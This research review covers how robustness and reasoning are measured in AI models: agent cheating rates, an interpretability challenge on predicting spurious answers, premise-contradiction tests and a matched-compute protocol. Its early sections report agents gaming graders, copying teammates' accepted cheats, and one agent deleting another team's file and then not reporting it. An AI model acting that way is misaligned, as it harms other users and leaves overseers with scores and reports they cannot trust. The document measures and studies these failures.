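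The safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It reports the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives further results and describes an agent that had to free space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a file that another team was using, then finished without reporting it.

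| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The uncertainty is large (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), so the order of the leading models isn't settled, but it can't explain the gap between the top and bottom of the table. These rates don't apply directly to mathematics benchmarks, where a model that submits only a number has much less to exploit.

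Cheating can hide a robustness gap. Suppose a model honestly solves 60% of the original tasks and 30% of the shifted ones, and fools the grader on half of the rest in each set. It then scores 80% and 65%, so the measured gap is 15 points instead of 30. If more test-time compute gives the model more time to find exploits, the measured gap may shrink further without any improvement in the model's reasoning.

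Cheating gets worse when several agents share their work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing. Rejecting the cheat did not stop it from spreading, since 34% of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's attempt.

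Hidden tests catch some cheating, and reading transcripts catches more. AISI, a UK institute, uses a language model to read each run and treats the cheating rates it finds as lower bounds, because the model can miss cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants exploits in programming tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one. This is more reliable than asking a model to judge, but it doesn't detect exploits that weren't planted.

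### Predicting robustness from inside a model

All of these tests measure a model's behavior. The AIMO Interpretability Challenge tests whether researchers can instead predict robustness from a model's internal workings. AIMO, the AI Mathematical Olympiad, is a competition for AI systems on unpublished problems. Entrants in the interpretability challenge get a problem and a model that solves it, and must predict whether the model will still succeed when the problem changes.

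In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) planned to use 180 olympiad-level problems, half of them unpublished. For each problem, mathematicians write a small program that computes the answer from the problem's constants, and they set limits on which constants make sense. Organizers can then generate many variants with known answers. The changes fall into seven families: rewording, renaming, moving the mathematics to a new setting, irrelevant information, typos, expert edits that keep the answer, and expert edits that leave the problem with no solution.

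The definition of a robust answer changed during the project. The Fields Model Initiative's website for the challenge, *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, classifies a model as spurious if it has even one verified spurious pattern. Under the proposal, an answer is spurious if the model fails on a majority of the variants. The published labels follow a third rule, which Ishraq and colleagues checked against all 82 published rows. This rule uses the worst-case drop defined earlier, the largest fall in accuracy from the original problem to any one family of changes, and applies only when the model always solves the original. The answer is robust if the drop is at most 0.10, spurious if it is at least 0.25, and unlabeled in between. For example, if a model is always right on the original, right 90% of the time after rewording and 70% after typos, its largest drop is 0.30, so the answer is labeled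 spurious.

Leaving out the middle cases removes some of the noise, but taking the largest of seven drops adds noise back. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving every version and gets ten runs at each. If it solves the original all ten times, it has a 40% chance of scoring 70% or lower on at least one of the seven families. The label would then be "spurious", even though none of the changes made the problem harder for the model.

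### The baselines and the difficulty probe

Štefánik and colleagues tested two baselines on one model, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 trained by DeepSeek. The first is a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's hidden states, the numbers passed between its layers. It was right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The second uses signs of uncertainty in the model's reasoning and reached 69.2%. Both figures have margins of error of several percentage points.

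The 58.4% accuracy is probably too high, because it comes from the best-performing layer. Ishraq and colleagues found that probes on individual layers averaged 50.1%, no better than chance. When they chose the layer using one part of the data and tested it on another, accuracy was 55.2%.

Their own entry, from November 2026, started from the observation that different models nearly always had the same label on a given problem. Robustness therefore looked like a property of the problem, so they tried to predict it from the problem's difficulty. They measured difficulty by how many tokens a small Qwen model wrote when solving 497 other olympiad problems. They trained linear probes to predict that number from each model's hidden states as it read a problem, before it wrote anything. They called the answer robust if the predicted difficulty was below a threshold.

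The difficulty probe got 28 of 34 labeled cases right, compared with 24 for predictions based on the length of the problem's text and 18 for always giving the same prediction for each model. Its advantage was smaller on the organizers' hidden validation cases. On the track for small models, it got 10 of 14 right, compared with nine for constant predictions. On the main track, it got 14 of 21 right, compared with 12.

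Several findings in the entry weaken the case for the probe:

- The researchers used the 34 cases to discover that easier problems were more robust, so those cases aren't an independent test of the idea.
- A model that saw only which words a problem contained ranked the 34 cases almost as well as the probe. On those cases, at least, hidden states may add little.
- Pushing a model's hidden states in the direction that the probe associates with difficulty changed the probe's later readings, but not how long the model reasoned. The probe may be reading a by-product that the model doesn't use.
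- On problems from the older MATH benchmark, the relationship reversed, and harder problems were more robust.

The reversal probably comes from how the organizers changed the problems. On MATH, moving a problem to a new setting determined most of the labels, and the easiest problems were moved about twice as often as the hardest. Among the 39 MATH problems that were never moved, easier problems were again more robust. The researchers chose that subset after seeing the reversal, so they offer this as only a plausible explanation.

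The small samples limit what can be concluded from the other results. The proposal projected about 1,200 training cases, but the entrants' labeled set had only 71, across 36 problems. One method that looked excellent in the researchers' own tests predicted only four of the 14 hidden cases correctly.

The challenge also includes one model, gpt-oss-120b, at three reasoning efforts. Its answers were robust in 5 of 7 published cases at low effort, 10 of 15 at medium and 13 of 15 at high. These results are compatible with extra reasoning making answers more robust, but also with it having no effect. The three efforts cover different sets of problems, because a case counts only if the model always solves the original problem at that effort.

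### Noticing a contradictory premise

Edits that make a problem unsolvable determine more of the olympiad labels than any other type of edit. In the sample of seven problems, they produced the largest drop 43% of the time, while changes such as rewording or typos rarely did. The labels therefore mostly reflect whether a model checks a problem's premises.

Ishraq and colleagues added a contradiction to each of 164 contest problems and tested whether models would point it out. Skywork, a 7-billion-parameter model, didn't do so in any of 274 responses, and in 44% of them it gave the original problem's answer. Returning the old answer suggests that the model solved the familiar problem and ignored the new premise. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model reached its 16,000-token limit in 79% of its responses.

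In another experiment, with different problems and a limit of 32,000 tokens, Qwen pointed out contradictions in about a third of its responses. The rate was 23% on the most familiar fifth of the problems, meaning those whose text was most predictable to the model, and 39% on the least familiar fifth. This link with familiarity weakened, and was no longer clearly different from zero, when the researchers compared problems of similar length. If the link is real, contamination could both inflate scores on the original problems and make the model less likely to point out contradictions in edited versions.

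A model can fail by ignoring a contradiction or by reasoning about it until its tokens run out. More tokens might help with the second failure but probably not with the first, so a robustness study should score unsolvable problems separately and record which failure occurred.

### Proofs of open problems

AI systems have now solved problems whose answers nobody knew. In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, mentions the announcement of a proof produced with Claude in Lean, a language for proofs that software can check, but leaves his assessment for a later post. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis came in October 2026.

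These results rule out copied answers, because there was no solution to copy. Gaming the grader is also unlikely, since a proof checker rejects invalid proofs and mathematicians can confirm that the formal statement matches the conjecture. A shortcut in the usual sense could not have worked either, because a proof has to be valid at every step, even if it reuses known ideas.

Published solutions to open problems don't measure a system's reliability, because most failures are never made public. If a company tries 12 open problems and solves ten, its system succeeds 83% of the time. If it tries 1,000 and solves ten, the rate is 1%. The public sees ten proofs in both cases. The lower rate may be good enough for mathematics, since a proof checker discards the failures, but the difference matters a lot to someone who needs an answer to one particular problem.

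Open problems are also unusual as adversarial problems, because they are ones that human mathematicians have failed to solve, whereas an adversarial test contains problems that a particular AI system fails. A model could prove a famous conjecture and still miscount the mugs in a picture. The proofs are strong evidence that AI systems can reason about problems far from anything in their training data, but weak evidence that they do so consistently. A company could provide better evidence of consistency by publishing the problems and its compute budget in advance, then reporting every result.

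### When the test hides competence

A test can also make a capable model look incapable. When Wu and colleagues wrapped MATH-500 problems in Qwen's official chat format, the base models, which had not trained on conversations, did much worse than on plain text. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning came from adapting to the format. After this training, the models mostly just reached the accuracy the base models already had on plain text.

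In two of the earlier examples, a low score mixed reasoning failures with other causes. An ARC-AGI-3 harness deleted a model's reasoning after each move, and the Apple study led to a dispute over output limits and impossible puzzles.

This error can distort the robustness gap in either direction. If a bad format lowers both scores, the gap may look small because the model does poorly on everything. If only the shifted problems trigger refusals or run into the token limit, the gap will look too large.

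Researchers can fix this by trying several formats and harnesses on practice problems and using the best one for both sets. Choosing it by its results on the test problems would repeat the mistake behind the 58.4% baseline. Researchers should also count refusals, cut-off answers and answers the grader couldn't read. If those make up most of the failures, the experiment hasn't yet tested the model's reasoning.

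### A protocol for matched compute

No study described so far combines all of these precautions. An experiment that did could follow these steps:

1. Before seeing any results, fix the models, the permitted changes and the compute budgets. Choose the format and harness on separate practice problems.
2. Write new original problems, each with four variants, and have independent solvers confirm every answer. When Ishraq and colleagues had three other models do this, 88% of rewordings passed but only 74% of problems moved to a new setting. Many of the rejections seemed to be the checkers' fault, so people should review those too.
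3. Have people attempt both sets, to see whether the variants are harder for them as well. Keep unsolvable problems in a set of their own.
4. Give every version the same limit on total tokens, at budgets such as 1,000, 4,000, 16,000 and 64,000. Count the tokens spent on extra samples, verifiers and tools.
5. Run each version eight times at each budget. If the problems came from a search for failures, discard the runs from the search and start again.
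6. Count a run that cheats as a failure. List refusals and cut-off answers separately.
7. At each budget, report average accuracy on both sets, the gap between them, and the share of problems solved in every version and on every attempt. To estimate the uncertainty, resample whole problems together with their variants, because a model's results on versions of the same problem tend to move together.
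8. Report the compute multiplier for at least two accuracy targets. If the shifted set never reaches a target, give the largest budget tried.
9. Repeat the experiment with problems from a different source, since the difficulty probe's relationship reversed when the source changed.

The number of problems matters more than the number of variants. Suppose the change in the gap from the smallest budget to the largest has a standard deviation of 40 points across problems. An experiment would then need about 500 problems to have an 80% chance of detecting an average change of five points. With the 30 problems from one year's AIME, it could reliably detect only an average change of about 20 points or more.

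Such an experiment would be feasible. With 500 problems, five versions of each and eight runs per budget, it would use at most 1.7 billion tokens per model. The o3 preview used more than three times as many on 100 ARC-AGI-1 tasks.
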